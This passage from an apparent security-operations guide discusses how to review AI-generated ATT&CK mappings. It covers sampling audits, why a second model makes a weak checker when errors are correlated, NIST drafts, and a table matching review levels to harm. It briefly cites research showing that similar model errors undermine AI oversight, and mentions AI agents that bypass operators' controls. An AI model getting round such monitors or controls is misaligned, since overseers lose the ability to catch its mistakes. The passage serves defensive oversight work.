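Auditing a sample measures the error rate but removes few errors. Among 1,347 mappings in a month, the freight company's false T1003.001 would have had less than a 5% chance of being one of the 60 the auditor read, so the rule for lsass.exe would almost certainly have gone live. Auditing a sample therefore suits mappings where the company can tolerate individual errors.

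### A second model as reviewer

Using a second model to check the first adds little if both make the same mistakes, though the low cost makes it appealing. Vasan and colleagues estimate that running the test data for all four of their experiments with GPT-5.5 costs about $84 at list prices, less than a SOC would pay an analyst for a day's work.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge other systems' answers. In their main group of ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

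effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Suppose two model reviewers each miss 20% of the unsupported mappings. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 4%, or about 18 of the month's 453. With a correlation of 0.21, both would miss about 7% (0.04 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 33 mappings. The second model still helps a lot in this example, but the correlation comes from other tasks, and nobody has measured it for ATT&CK mappings.

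A stronger second model may not be more independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of this trend.

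Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study covered only two decision models.

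In the evidence closest to threat intelligence, different models also made some of the same errors. All three models that Vasan and colleagues tested missed masquerading. When told to remove a victim's details from reports while keeping the reports useful, all three also missed the same three internal addresses. GLM 5.2 missed nothing else in that test, so adding either of the other models would not have caught anything it missed. Vasan and colleagues attribute the recurring errors to how they posed the tasks rather than to any one model. If they are right, a second model with the same instructions will tend to repeat those errors. A separate checking step also leaves errors. In IntelEX, nearly one in five techniques that passed the check was wrong.

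A second model is still useful for deciding what people should read first. It should come from a different developer and have a different task, such as finding the passage that shows a technique, or answering "none" if there isn't one. It should not see the first model's explanation. Mappings on which the two models disagree go to the front of the queue. Agreement is weaker evidence, so mappings on which they agree should stay in the random sample, and a reviewer should still check any that feed a rule or report.

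Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. A SOC that has built a test with planted errors for its analysts can give the same test to both models. If the second model accepts most of the false mappings that the first tends to produce, the SOC can skip the second model's review because it would be useless.

### Official guidance

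NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) is the official text closest to this problem. It covers the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes. In one example, a model maps a bank's policies and interview notes to those outcomes, which resembles mapping an incident report to techniques. The guide calls for qualified people always to review AI-generated content before an organisation uses it in decisions. It also calls for AI-assisted mappings to keep their identifiers, source context, provenance and status, and its glossary defines "proposed" as a label for mappings that still need expert review.

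In its draft *Using AI for CSF 2.0 Analysis and Reporting* (2026), NIST asks for review before *use in decisions*. This allows an archive of unreviewed proposals but not an unreviewed mapping in a board paper. It's debatable whether an automatically deployed detection rule counts as a decision, but I'd treat it as one because somebody will act on its alerts. NIST also suggests comparing several AI tools when validating output, though the caution about shared errors applies here. The draft was open for comment until 15 October 2026.

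In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) list possible uses of AI in cyber defence, including profiling attackers with ATT&CK tools, writing incident reports and helping security chiefs explain risk to executives. They warn that AI can give confident but incorrect answers, and advise organisations to keep evaluating whether its capabilities are mature enough for their needs. In a law firm's summary, *Cyber AI Profiles*, Farmer and Abutouq read the part on defence as highlighting human oversight for legal and regulatory compliance.

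This is also a preliminary draft. Its project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows public working sessions on it in April and May 2026. The new name reflects an executive order that directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency for developers whose AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. A SOC can't use them to decide how many mappings to check. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response for AI.

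### Choosing a level of review

A SOC can use all three policies at once. The table bases the level of review on the harm an error would do, how easily the SOC could undo it, and the quality of the evidence. *Direct* evidence is a passage or log event that shows the behaviour happening. *Indirect* evidence only suggests it, as a port number suggests web traffic.

| Use of the mapping | Harm if it is wrong | Undoing it | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
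|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the SOC's own archive | An analyst opens the wrong report | Easy | Automate, audit a sample | Automate, mark as "proposed", audit a sample |
| One-off search of the logs | A few wasted hours | Easy | Automate, audit a sample | Automate, audit a sample |
| Live detection rule or coverage map | False alarms, or a gap that nobody sees | Possible if each entry links to its review record | One reviewer | Hold until there is more evidence |
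| Intelligence shared with other organisations | Recipients repeat the error | Hard | One reviewer before release | Hold until there is more evidence |
| Board paper or regulatory filing | Misdirected spending or legal trouble | Hard | Two reviewers who work separately | The same, with the claim marked as unconfirmed |

A mapping with no quotation or log event behind it shouldn't enter any row. Software can enforce this rule, but it can't reliably distinguish direct evidence from indirect. A model's own judgement of its evidence is good enough for the first two rows, where mistakes do little harm, but the reviewer makes that judgement for the other three.

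The freight company wants to use all six of its mappings in detection rules, so a person would review all six. At three minutes each, that takes 18 minutes.

A SOC can loosen the review for one kind of mapping at a time, for example scheduled tasks in its own incident reports. It should first meet several conditions:

1. The team has reviewed that kind of mapping for a set period. Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days of an AI deployment especially important for looking back at its decisions, though he gives no data for that range.
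2. A random sample of that kind meets an error limit that the team set beforehand.
3. The auditors have taken a test with planted errors, so the team knows roughly how many mistakes they miss.
4. The team has practised withdrawing a mapping and found every rule, chart and report that used it.
5. A named person can restore full review without asking for permission.

It makes sense to start with the first two rows of the table. A good audit result is a weak reason to stop reviewing board papers and regulatory filings, because there are few of them and a single error can be expensive.

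Full review should return automatically when the model, prompt, ATT&CK release or type of source changes, and continue until a new sample passes. It should also return if errors in a routine sample exceed the limit, if an unsupported mapping reaches a live rule or the board, or if a log source stops sending data. If the team is too busy to review everything during a major incident, it can act on proposed mappings through searches and other reversible steps, keep them labeled "proposed", and review them before anyone writes the final report.
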